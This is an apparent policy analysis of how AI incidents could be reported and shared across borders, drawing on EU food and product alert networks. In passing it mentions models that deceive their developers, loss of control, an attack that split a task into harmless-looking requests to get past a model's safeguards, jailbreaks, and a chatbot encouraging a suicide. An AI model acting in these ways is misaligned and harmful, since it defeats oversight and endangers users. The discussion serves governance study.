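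The arrangement makes sense because the Commission already has sole responsibility for general-purpose models, and a single office that sees all of a provider's incidents is more likely to notice a pattern than 27 authorities that each see a few. But RASFF's central hub must relay warnings to every member, while the amended AI Act requires the hub to inform only one.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system causes one incident in one event. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. No single provider would have had an obvious incident to report.

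They also point to a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its work into harmless-looking tasks for the company's Claude model. They doubt that this attack would clearly count under the draft. For frontier models, the Code of Practice probably fills that gap, because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days. It probably also answers their complaint that the draft gives users and researchers no way to report, because it requires signatories to tell third parties about reporting channels. Their objection about interacting systems is harder to answer, because the code, like the draft, has each provider report on its own model.

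### What happens after a report arrives

Under the European Commission's code, a company's initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events and the model involved. The company also explains what it has done and what it recommends the authorities do. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any failure of the model's safeguards. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

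These updates resemble RASFF's follow-up notifications, except that a single company writes them all. The AI Office has no shared file that a Portuguese or Polish regulator could add to, like the one that grew from Italy's notification in the formula case. Article 55 requires providers to report to national authorities "as appropriate", which leaves much to the provider's judgement. Neither Article 55 nor the code sets a deadline for the AI Office to pass anything on.

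The rules for high-risk systems are stricter for both providers and national authorities. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and correct the fault, but it must warn the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This warning matters more for software than for food, because a provider can overwrite a faulty version within minutes, while a factory that destroys a batch usually still has samples. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them.

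A national authority that suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office violates the law can ask the AI Office to act. It sends the request through its country's single point of contact, so the AI Act already has something like RASFF's contact points. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, while the Commission has 24 hours to relay a RASFF alert. The two limits are not strictly comparable, since the first is for an enforcement decision and the second for a warning, but the AI Act has no equivalent of the faster procedure for these requests.

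California's statute allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators. Most of the largest US providers have their headquarters in California, so the state's emergency office may become one of the best-informed authorities in the world on frontier model incidents, with no explicit mandate to share that information abroad.

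### The link to Safety Gate

The high-risk rules do connect to an existing alert network. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, "in accordance with Article 20 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020". Notifications under that article go into Safety Gate, the EU's alert network for dangerous non-food products.

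The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out the procedure. An authority that has taken measures under Article 20 submits a "serious risk notification". The Commission checks that the notification is complete, normally within four working days, then validates it, which sends it to all other members. Selected details appear on a public website. Other authorities look for the product in their markets and report whether they found it and what they did. If they found it and took no action, they must explain why.

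Safety Gate has the staff, software and working practices that a new network would lack. More than half of its alerts in 2025 concerned cosmetics and toys, and follow-up actions rose by 35%, according to the European Commission.

AI incidents would fit awkwardly into this system. National authorities can open three types of notification in Safety Gate, all for cases where they have taken or are planning a measure against the product. Article 73 requires a notification even if the authority takes no measure. The Safety Gate form has fields for a barcode and batch number, where available, and for pictures of the product and its packaging. A hospital's AI software may have none of these, and a regulator elsewhere would need to know which version the hospital was running on the day of the incident. The Commission could fix these problems by adding a new type of notification and a new form.

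More seriously, the link does not cover general-purpose models. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's (2025) consultation draft of the guidance excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers report those incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, which does not refer to Article 20 or Safety Gate.

A fault in a model could still be reported to Safety Gate indirectly, if another company had built the model into a high-risk system and that system caused a serious incident. The notification would then describe that company's product, so authorities might remove a faulty triage tool from hospitals without learning that a dozen other tools used the same model.

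For high-risk systems that frontier providers build themselves, the 2026 amendments seem to remove even this route. Providers report directly to the AI Office, and paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 apply, but the link to Article 20 is in paragraph 11. The Commission would have the information and could send its own alerts to member states under Safety Gate's rules, but Article 73 would no longer require a national authority to enter the incident in the network. The EU's existing alert system is therefore least likely to carry warnings about the companies that develop the most capable models.

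### What the surveys of 2026 found

Few governments have gone as far as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the survey's four areas, one of which was incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

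The reporting duties that existed mostly used channels created for other purposes and covered only the companies already using them. For example, a bank might have to tell its financial supervisor that an AI model had failed, because banks already report serious computer failures, while a law firm with the same problem would have nobody to tell. An alert network's contact point in such a country would have to collect reports from several supervisors, some of which may not consider themselves AI regulators.

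Schwab and colleagues also discuss a comparison by Gomez and others of California's law with the EU Act, which identified several gaps. There is no duty to report near misses, although California's clause on deceptive models covers one narrow type of event before harm occurs. There is also no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a model deleted a few files at each of 500 clinics, no single loss might be serious enough to report, even though the total would be far larger than the loss at the Portuguese hospital. The EU code allows a provider to combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious on its own. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the jurisdictions they studied.

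*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) surveyed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It similarly found that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also lists the exchange of risk information across borders among the most evident gaps. The survey relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed any confidential arrangements between governments, and the real position may be somewhat better.

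Public records of the reports that governments receive are much harder to find than figures on AI incidents in general. To show that incidents are rising, Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But those totals are based on press coverage, so readers can learn little from them about what companies have told regulators in confidence. From 2027, California's statute requires the state to publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which should give outsiders some official figures.

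Those figures will need careful interpretation because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, there is no agreed way to count a failure that recurs or that affects many separate deployments of one model. One authority could record the failure at the 500 clinics as a single incident, while another could record it as 500.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok discovered they could upload photographs of real people and have it "undress" them. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, including images of children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. No country had a formal channel for warning others about such an incident or comparing responses.

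Regulators acted separately over about a month. India demanded a compliance report on 2 January 2026. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X, the social network that carries Grok, to preserve its internal documents about the chatbot. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. In Brazil, prosecutors gave X five days to stop Grok producing the images. French prosecutors widened an existing inquiry and searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

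These authorities could discover the problem without a report from xAI, because users were posting the images publicly on X. But they lacked information from inside the company, such as how many images showed people in their country, which safeguards xAI had changed and whether the changes worked. India, the Commission and Ofcom each had to seek evidence for themselves. If regulators had shared a reporting channel, a British test showing that Grok still produced the images after a fix could have helped Malaysia decide whether to lift its block.

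Just Security attributes the outcome to missing infrastructure, not a lack of political will, and proposes a rapid-response network of national AI institutes. The closest existing channel it identifies is the round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which is only for police cooperation between countries that have joined the treaty.

The case supports this argument only in part. Major governments responded within days, so an alert would have saved them little time. xAI then stopped Grok from making the images in places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could still make them. That difference came from national law, and regulators could not have removed it by sharing information. Since 2 December 2026, EU amendments published on EUR-Lex have banned AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse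 material.

The incident would not have met California's definition of a reportable incident, because it involved neither physical injury nor a catastrophic risk. In the EU it arguably breached laws that protect fundamental rights, and the Code of Practice allows 15 days to report such breaches. If xAI had learned of the problem on 1 January, its report would have been due on 16 January, after India, the Commission, Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom had acted.

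## Deciding what must be notified, and how fast

When a company reports an incident, only one regulator learns of it. That regulator must decide whether its counterparts abroad need to know, and how soon. Food authorities in RASFF made that decision more than 5,000 times in 2025, using a short set of questions.

### How RASFF sorts a hazard

The categories come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1715*. An official with a bad laboratory result or a report from a company can work through them in order.

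The official first asks whether the product poses any risk to health, since many breaches of food law do not. The European Commission's *Standard operating procedures of the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed* (2016), a handbook for contact points, describes breaches that members kept out of RASFF, such as food obviously contaminated with dead parasites, a missing certificate that did not affect safety, and a misleading label that endangered nobody. Authorities exchange messages about such cases through a separate network for ordinary breaches.

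When a product poses a risk, the type of notification depends partly on where the product is. When officials turn a cargo away at the EU's external border for health reasons, they send a border rejection notification, which every border post receives so that the importer cannot bring the same goods in elsewhere, as the European Commission's *About the notifications* explains.

For a product already inside the EU, the official uses an alert notification when a serious risk requires, or might require, rapid action by another member, and an information notification for any other risk. The official marks an information notification "for follow-up" if the product is or may be on another member's market, and "for attention" if it is only in the notifying country, never went on sale or is no longer on sale.

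Officials use a news notification for a risk they cannot yet specify, because their information comes from an informal source, is unverified or does not identify the product.

| Category | When members use it | Contact point's deadline | Commission's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Serious risk; another member must or might have to act quickly | 48 hours | Check and relay within 24 hours |
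| Information for follow-up | Product is or may be on another member's market; no rapid action needed | Without undue delay | Check and relay without undue delay |
| Information for attention | Product is only in the notifying country, never on sale or no longer on sale | Without undue delay | Check and relay without undue delay |
| Border rejection | Officials refused the goods at the border because of a health risk | Without undue delay, directly to other members | Check afterwards |
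| News | Informal source, unverified facts or unidentified product | None; sending is optional | Check and relay without undue delay |

Officials judge how serious a hazard is separately from how urgent the message is. Under the 2016 handbook, they evaluate the risk as if consumers could buy the product, and only then consider where it actually is. A serious hazard can therefore be placed in a low-priority category. Rice News Today's *Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) Report* (2026) reproduces two notifications, both rated "serious". One, from the Netherlands about contaminants in rice bran oil from India, went out as an alert on 29 January 2026, and the other went out as information for attention.

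This separation would suit AI models well. A regulator could rate a model as dangerous and still tell its counterparts that they don't need to act yet, because nobody outside the company can use the model.

### How officials judge "serious"

One of the 2016 handbook's two lists of hazards contains those that members had treated as requiring rapid action, so in practice an official can presume they are serious. The list includes bacteria above the EU's safety criteria, packaged food with an allergen missing from the label, and carcinogens above a legal limit. It also includes pesticide residues if a person could easily exceed the acute reference dose, the amount that someone can eat in a day without appreciable risk.

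The other list contains hazards that might require rapid action, depending on the case. Examples are foreign bodies, ready-to-eat food that has become unsafe because it got too warm, and baby food with the wrong composition. The last item covers any other risk, including emerging ones. Both lists are illustrative, and members remain responsible for judging each case. Individual entries may have changed, because the European Commission has since revised the procedures, most recently with version 3.3 on 8 April 2026, according to its *Alert and Cooperation Network (ACN)*.

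Legal limits make most of these decisions quick. EU law treats food that breaks a specific safety rule as unsafe unless a risk assessment shows otherwise, so an official who finds too much cadmium in rice does not have to prove that anyone would fall ill. Members can keep the case out of RASFF if an assessment shows that the rice is harmless.

Where no limit exists, officials use toxicology. For a carcinogen, they estimate how much a person would consume in a short period and compare that with the intake toxicologists consider tolerable. For an entirely new type of risk, the notifying member must supply a full risk assessment. If the member has none, the Commission should ask EFSA for one.

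Members can also reuse one another's risk evaluations. The Commission keeps a collection of past ones, and a contact point can adapt one to a similar case after checking that it fits. An AI network could start such a collection with its first notification, long before any legislature had set a limit. After a few years, its members would have precedents for what counts as serious.

The current iRASFF form requires a risk decision and has a field for the evaluation behind it, according to the European Commission's *Risk panel*. Officials do not have to be certain. The handbook allowed them to enter "undecided", and entries from early 2026 listed by Rice News Today use intermediate ratings, such as "potentially serious" for pesticides in French rice cakes and "potential risk" for cadmium in rice from Ecuador.

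### The deadlines

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1715* requires a contact point to submit an alert without undue delay, and at the latest within 48 hours of receiving a report of the risk. The Commission then has 24 hours to check the alert and relay it to the other members. If a laboratory tells the contact point about *Salmonella* in a cheese at 9 a.m. on Monday, the alert must reach the Commission by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and the other members by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

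The contact point may not know by Wednesday which shops received the cheese. The regulation requires the contact point to include all the information it has, but missing facts must not unduly delay an alert. The handbook advised sending what is known, noting what is still to come, and supplying the rest in a follow-up notification. No one who handles an alert on its way to the Commission should keep it for more than 24 hours.

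Deadlines continue to run over weekends, and each contact point must have an officer on duty at all hours. Outside office hours, the sender calls the Commission's emergency number, and the Commission then alerts the countries concerned by phone.

If new facts show that an information notification should have been an alert, a member sends a follow-up that changes the category, and the alert deadlines apply to it. An official who is unsure can therefore choose the milder category and change it to an alert later.

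The main weakness is that the 48 hours begin when the contact point hears of the risk, not when an inspector takes a sample or a company sees its first bad result. In the formula case, almost all the delay came before that point. Under the 2016 handbook, the period began somewhat earlier, when a serious risk was reported to the competent authority, which in some countries is a local office several steps from the contact point. Britain's rules for serious cross-border health threats are stricter, giving its public health agencies 24 hours from when they first become aware of the threat, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *UK focal point communications protocol on serious cross border threats to health*.

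For less urgent messages, the handbook interpreted "without undue delay" to mean that a contact point could explain any substantial delay, and it advised recording the reasons. The same rule would be sensible for less urgent AI notifications, since a fixed deadline would push officials to rush messages that nobody needs to read that day.

An AI network would gain most from copying the rule that missing facts should not delay a notification. A laboratory can usually confirm *Salmonella* within days, but engineers may need weeks to find out why a model deleted a hospital's files, and they may never be sure. If regulators waited to learn the cause before notifying each other, hospitals in other countries would keep using the model.

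### The international test

INFOSAN's members exchange information about events of international significance, a looser standard than RASFF's. Part of that standard comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for FAO and WHO. Its guidelines on exchanging information in emergencies define a food safety emergency as a serious foodborne risk that authorities have not yet controlled and that requires urgent action. Even a highly toxic shipment would probably not qualify if it were already sealed in a warehouse.

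The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, supply a more exact test. When officials learn of a health event, which may involve food, they ask four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

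If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. This legal duty applies to food events too, even though INFOSAN is voluntary. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, countries must notify WHO of even a single case, without applying the four questions.

According to the European Commission, the iRASFF form has a box that officials tick if INFOSAN should be informed of a notification, and a field for the reason. When a product came from or went to a country without access to iRASFF, the Commission must also inform that country without undue delay.

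The treaty's test suits a new technology better than RASFF's in one way, because it lets officials notify a strange event that is crossing borders before they know how serious it is. Those two features are enough to meet the test. In RASFF, officials could report such an event only as a news item or an information notification.

But the question about international spread would be almost useless for frontier models. Popular models cross borders as soon as they are released, so the answer would nearly always be yes, and a yes to any one of the other questions would then require a notification. An AI version could replace it with the question RASFF uses to separate alerts from its other messages, which is whether regulators in other countries need to act.

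### Risk and harm as triggers

A RASFF member can send an alert before anyone falls ill, but many AI laws, including (for the most part) the EU AI Act, require companies to report only after someone has suffered harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that serious events go unreported as a result.

They reason that a provider can often see the dangerous event but not its consequences. Suppose a provider's records show that its model gave a user accurate help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The provider would not see what the user did next. A duty to notify that began only with confirmed harm would therefore depend on information the provider is unlikely ever to have.

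They would limit reporting before harm to cases that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. They consider California's clause on models that deceive their developers the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm. That somewhat understates the European rules, because the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also covers the theft of a model's parameters.

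There is a reasonable case for using harm as the trigger for notification. A death or a power cut leaves evidence, and a court can decide whether it happened. A company that faces fines for failing to report needs to know what it must report, and "serious risk" has no settled meaning for AI. Regulators who exchange warnings need less precision, because nobody fines a food authority for sending an alert that turns out to be unnecessary.

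Companies could therefore report only harm while regulators warn one another about risk, but the regulators would then have to find the risks themselves. Food authorities can do that, since most RASFF notifications come from official controls, according to the 2016 handbook. Unless AI regulators tested models on a similar scale, companies would have to report risks as well.

### Proposals for AI triggers

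Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure with eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An official first checks that AI contributed to the event and that no existing law excludes it, as some do for military systems. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's parameters, and a developer's loss of control over a model. This list is based on the treaty's rule on smallpox.

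For other events, the official looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and assesses them together. The official then grades the harm on a five-level scale, and asks whether other countries must help contain the event and whether it will do irreversible damage across borders. Finally, the official checks for near misses that reveal a fault other systems may share. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". An "alert" here only calls for sharing information or supporting another country, so it is closer to RASFF's information notification than to RASFF's alert.

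They tested the procedure on ten incidents and variations of them. It escalated five, including a state-sponsored cyberattack and a set of sexual deepfakes, produced two alerts, and discarded three incidents, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Discarding the ricin case is surprising because help with chemical weapons is on the procedure's always-notify list, though the model may have given the plotters too little help to count.

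The deepfake case also shows how much the severity scale leaves to judgement. An incident must reach level 4 to escalate on the basis of harm. When the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the deepfakes and a separate case about psychological harm reached only level 3 in any single category. Both escalated when the researchers assessed the harm in aggregate, so two regulators could easily have reached different results.

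The test is informative about incidents that existing rules miss, but it cannot show how many needless alerts the procedure would produce, because the researchers chose ten incidents that were already notable. Measuring false alarms would require running the procedure on several hundred ordinary failures.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring AI providers to write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens such a claim, and the provider would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

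If a hobbyist with no security training then used the model to break into a bank's test server, the provider would have to report it, even if the bank lost nothing. The definition also adapts as models change, because each provider has already set out what would have to go wrong, so legislators do not have to foresee every way a model might fail.

However, providers would be writing their own reporting duties. A company that made vague claims would have far less to report than a competitor that made precise ones. The same jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, might count as an incident at one company and not at another. Regulators could address this by prescribing a standard set of claims, much as food law sets limits that every producer must meet.

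The definition could also produce too many reports, because users constantly find new jailbreaks and almost any of them weakens some claim a little. A threshold such as "weakens the claim enough that the company would no longer have released the model" would reduce the number, but it would also bring back much of the judgement that the definition was supposed to remove.

Ortega designed the regime only for the United States and only for extreme threats, using nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens as models. Under it, the US government would learn of a risk quickly but would still need a rule for warning other governments, and governments are least inclined to share information about national security.

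A duty to report near misses can discourage companies from looking for them. A provider that tests its models thoroughly will find more near misses than a careless one, and will look worse in the statistics. This is the best reason to keep such reports voluntary and confidential. US aviation has done so for decades through a NASA programme that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes.

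But aviation does not rely on goodwill for the most serious near misses. As Gomez and colleagues point out, international aviation rules require countries to investigate near misses, on the principle that the purpose is not to assign blame. RASFF's compulsory notices of border rejections are a weaker precedent, because a border inspector who finds mould toxins in a cargo of nuts has no reason to hide them, whereas a company has reason to hide its own near miss. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of near misses that involve weapons, stolen model parameters or loss of control, and to protect companies that report others voluntarily.

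### The RASFF rule applied to three invented cases

Suppose the United States belongs to an AI network with RASFF's rules, and a US provider tests a model two months before its planned release and discovers that it can guide someone with no training through making a nerve agent. The US regulator would rate the risk as serious, because it would assess the model as if the public could use it. But since the model is not on the market, the regulator would send an "information notification for attention".

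Regulators elsewhere would learn that models are reaching this capability and could test the ones already on sale in their countries, without having to act urgently on this one.

The US regulator might never find out, because a food company only has to report harmful food that it has sold, and this provider has sold nothing. Whether an AI model is on the market is also a poor guide to its danger, since employees may use it for months before its release and thieves could copy its parameters. An AI rule should depend on who can run the model. If anyone outside the provider's control could run it, the case would become an alert.

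**One jailbreak that works on several providers' models.** A researcher in Lyon finds a jailbreak that makes models from five US and Chinese companies explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. People use these models in every member country, and only the companies can fix them, so the companies' home states must act quickly. If the risk is serious, the jailbreak should be classed as an alert.

RASFF's format fits this case less well than its categories do, because a notification identifies a product and the hazard here is a method that works on many products. In the formula case, one contaminated oil led to 13 original notifications, which authorities then had to connect. Opening a single notification about the jailbreak and adding each affected model as a follow-up would work better. Regulators would also have to test models that the researcher had not tried.

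It is harder to say whether the risk is serious. The jailbreak might work once in 200 attempts, or the instructions might contain mistakes that would stop a beginner but not a biologist. The French regulator would have no set limit to consult, as a food official does for *Listeria* in cheese.

Suppose a man in Warsaw takes his own life after three weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and his sister sends the transcripts to a Polish regulator. Under RASFF's rules, the regulator could send a news notification the same day, before anyone had checked whether the transcripts were complete, and other members could look for similar cases. If the transcripts proved genuine and showed that the model had encouraged him, a follow-up could turn the news notification into an alert.

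This is much faster than the EU code's procedure, which gives a provider ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved. The speed comes from having a category for unverified information. The AI laws mostly have a single threshold, so an event either becomes a formal report or remains unknown to other regulators.

The RASFF questions are less helpful for deciding whether the model is defective. A laboratory can check whether the formula left in a tin contains cereulide, but a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. It also has so many users that some will take their own lives for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania.

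They propose that regulators set a tolerance for harms like these, which have no clear beginning or end, and act when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would show whether a new version of a model was worse for vulnerable users than the previous one. Someone would still have to read the transcripts to determine whether the model contributed to the death in Warsaw.

### What could stand in for a contamination limit

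A contamination limit is a number with a standard method of measurement, and the law presumes that food above the limit is unsafe. The numbers in AI laws serve other purposes. California's law uses 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers, and 50 deaths or serious injuries to describe the size of a disaster. The French regulator could not use either number to judge whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

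Some companies rate the risks of their own models. Ortega notes that OpenAI rated chemical and biological risk as low for GPT-4o and medium for its later o1 model. But a regulator in Chile cannot assume that OpenAI's "medium" means the same as another company's.

Gomez and colleagues suggest looking at DORA, the EU's rules for computer failures in finance. These use measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or losses above €100,000, and they require firms to add up incidents with the same cause. Similar thresholds would work for the deletion of hospital records but not for the nerve agent, because they measure the extent of a failure that has already begun.

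Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for other consumer products, is a more promising precedent because it covers many hazards that have no numerical limit. The European Commission regulation that governs it includes criteria for assessing the level of risk. In the method that authorities have long used, an official describes how a product could injure someone, estimates how likely each step is, and combines the probability with the severity of the injury. A toy with a small part that comes off easily scores highly because a child could choke on it. BAuA's *Safety Gate*, guidance from Germany's institute for occupational safety, acknowledges that such an assessment remains subjective and advises authorities to document it well.

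Probability would be harder to estimate for AI, because it depends on both the model and how many people want to misuse it. Regulators know roughly how often toddlers put things in their mouths, but they have no similar figure for how often people who want to make a nerve agent ask a chatbot for help.

An AI network could start with a short list of events that its members presume to be serious, and let members judge all other events and document their reasons. Theft of a model's parameters would be on the list, just as certain prohibited substances are on RASFF's. Members could add numerical limits later, once several regulators had run the same tests on the same models. Early decisions would be slower and less consistent without these limits, but RASFF also began without fully common limits.

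### Too many alerts or too few

Broadening the trigger for notification produces more false alarms, while narrowing it misses more real dangers. An example with invented numbers helps to show which problem is worse. Suppose that 1,000 AI failures come to light in a year, and 20 are dangerous enough that other countries should act. A harm-based rule picks up eight of the 20, because nobody has yet suffered provable harm in the other twelve. It also picks up 12 of the other 980 failures. A risk-based rule picks up 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980.

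| | Harm-based rule | Risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures notified, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Harmless failures notified, out of 980 | 12 | 98 |
| Total notifications | 20 | 116 |
| Dangerous failures as a share of notifications | 40% | 16% |

If the network has 30 members and each spends four hours on a notification at €60 an hour, one notification costs €7,200 across the network. The risk-based rule adds 96 notifications, at a cost of about €690,000, and catches ten additional dangerous failures, or about €69,000 for each. A serious cyberattack on a hospital can cost far more, so staff time alone is a weak argument against the risk-based rule.

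A stronger objection to the risk-based rule is that officials may stop reading notifications carefully if five in six turn out to be harmless. Suppose members act on 90% of the eight genuine warnings sent under the harm-based rule, or about seven. Under the risk-based rule, they would act on the same number by responding to only 40% of the 18 genuine warnings. The risk-based rule is therefore better unless the extra notifications cut members' response rate by more than half.

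That could happen if the trigger were very broad. If Ortega's "any event" led companies to report half of the harmless failures, and a regulator passed all the reports on, the network would carry 508 notifications a year. Fewer than 4% would be genuine, and each extra genuine case caught would cost about €350,000. That might still be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe, but a small regulator could hardly give each notification the attention the calculation assumes.

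RASFF members can handle far more than 116 notifications a year because the categories show which ones can safely wait. Only 27% of RASFF notifications in 2025 were alerts, or about four a day. If the same proportion of the 116 AI notifications were alerts, members would receive about 32 a year and could read the other 84 when they had time. This depends on officials assigning the categories correctly, and an official who expects colleagues to ignore anything less than an alert will be tempted to call everything an alert.

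## Checking and relaying alerts, and getting states to send them

RASFF and INFOSAN deliver alerts through fairly simple office routines that an AI network could copy at little cost. Persuading governments to send alerts that embarrass them or hurt their own companies is much harder, and neither network has fully managed it.

### The contact point and the hub

Inspectors in Munich who find *Listeria* in an Italian cheese report it to Germany's contact point rather than directly to Italy. Germany's contact point notifies the Commission, which relays the notification to Italy's contact point. Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, all communication within RASFF goes through these contact points. Each must be able to send an incoming notification immediately to the right authority in its own country. This route saves time because the Munich inspectors don't need to know which Italian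 office supervises the dairy.

Every contact point must have an officer on duty at all hours, so the network depends on accurate phone lists. The European Commission publishes updated lists of staff and emergency contacts on the 16th of each month, according to its *Updating ACN contact points information* (2021). If iRASFF breaks down, members email their alerts and announce them by phone.

On the platform, a "creator" can write a notification, but a "validator" has to approve it, as the European Commission's *Downstream distribution of iRASFF notifications* (2022) explains. The Commission's 2016 handbook advised contact points to have someone other than the author make the final checks. A RASFF notification receives its reference number only once the Commission has validated it, according to the Commission's *General information panel*.

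Before relaying an alert, the Commission checks six things:

- whether the notification is complete and legible
- whether it cites the correct legal basis, though a mistake here cannot stop the relay if there is a risk
- whether it falls within RASFF's scope
- whether the essential information is in a language the other contact points will easily understand
- whether it complies with the regulation
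- whether the same company, hazard or country of origin has come up before

For the last check, the handbook defined a country of origin as recurrent if members notified the same hazard from it six times in six months, and a company as recurrent if they notified it three times in three months. When the Commission disagreed with a category or found gaps, it asked the contact point about them and could suspend the notification until it received a reply. It entered its own agreed edits as follow-ups so that every member could see the changes.

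The list does not require the Commission to check whether the laboratory was right. Its staff can ask questions about an analysis, but each member remains responsible for the data it enters, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Any member can ask the Commission to withdraw an alert based on unfounded information, but the country that sent it has to agree.

A small staff could run the same checks on AI notifications. The check for recurrence would be the most useful, because it could connect a report from Portugal with one from Chile about the same model. The hub would have to count reports by model and type of fault instead of by country of origin, because a count by country would flag the United States every month and give regulators no useful information.

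Counting by type of fault requires common categories, which don't yet exist. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI counts users with "risk factors" for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations. The two measures overlap, but a hub couldn't add their results together.

### Relaying alerts outside the EU

Under the 2016 handbook, the Commission warned a country outside RASFF by giving its contact point access to a separate copy of the notification, with commercially sensitive details removed as far as possible. If the country had not named a contact point, the EU's diplomatic mission there could pass on the warning. Automatic emails went out at the end of the working day, but the Commission could send very urgent notifications directly.

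The INFOSAN Secretariat receives daily information on all serious risks in RASFF that involve countries outside Europe, according to Savelli, Bradshaw and colleagues in *The FAO/WHO International Food Safety Authorities Network in Review, 2004–2018*. Every national RASFF contact point is also a member of INFOSAN, so the same officials can answer questions from both networks.

INFOSAN's Secretariat shares details of an event only after a national authority has validated them. This rule keeps rumours out of the network, which matters because a false one can quickly close a country's export markets. But it also gives governments some control over when others find out, because the Secretariat can't share details of a contaminated shipment if the only authority that knows about it doesn't report it.

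Patients in other countries sometimes provide a way round this problem. PulseNet International, a network of laboratories that compare the genetic profiles of bacteria, has often been the first to tell the Secretariat that an outbreak had crossed a border. According to *The utilisation of tools to facilitate cross-border communication*, the 2021 review of practice since 1995, New Zealand investigated a *Salmonella* outbreak linked to Turkish tahini, a sesame paste, in late 2012. A few months later, laboratories found an indistinguishable strain in patients in the United States. After an INFOSAN alert, the Turkish authorities found that the products had also gone to 13 other countries.

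For AI, the equivalent evidence would come from regulators and researchers who test models in any country where people can use them. The validation rule should therefore let any member confirm an incident it has observed itself. If only the provider's home state could validate an incident, that state could block a warning by not replying.

### How often INFOSAN's members reply

Savelli and colleagues analysed the 293 events that INFOSAN handled from 2011 to 2017, about 42 a year. Nine states were each involved in 24 or more events, led by the United States with 91, China with 64 (including Hong Kong and Macao) and Canada with 60. Another 123 states were involved in three or fewer, including 36 that were involved in none. An event involved four states on average, though one involved 73.

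The study concludes that a fairly small group of active members supplies most of the information, but its figures on involvement support this only weakly. A state counted as involved if the Secretariat contacted it because it had produced, exported or imported the food, or because people there were ill, so it could be involved in dozens of events without volunteering anything. The study also found a correlation of 0.92 between involvement and the value of a country's food exports, but a large exporter will be contacted more often almost by definition. The 36 states that were never involved may have had no international incidents, failed to detect any, or kept quiet about those they found.

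The study's figures on replies are better evidence, because they show how members responded when the Secretariat asked them directly. It sent 459 requests for information about 192 events and asked members to acknowledge each within 24 hours. Members acknowledged 45% of the requests within that time and 55% overall. They supplied the information for 69%, which is higher because some members answered without first acknowledging the request.

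| WHO region | Requests | Acknowledged within 24 hours | Acknowledged at all | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 22 | 36% | 55% | 32% |
| Americas | 124 | 63% | 69% | 78% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 15 | 20% | 47% | 40% |
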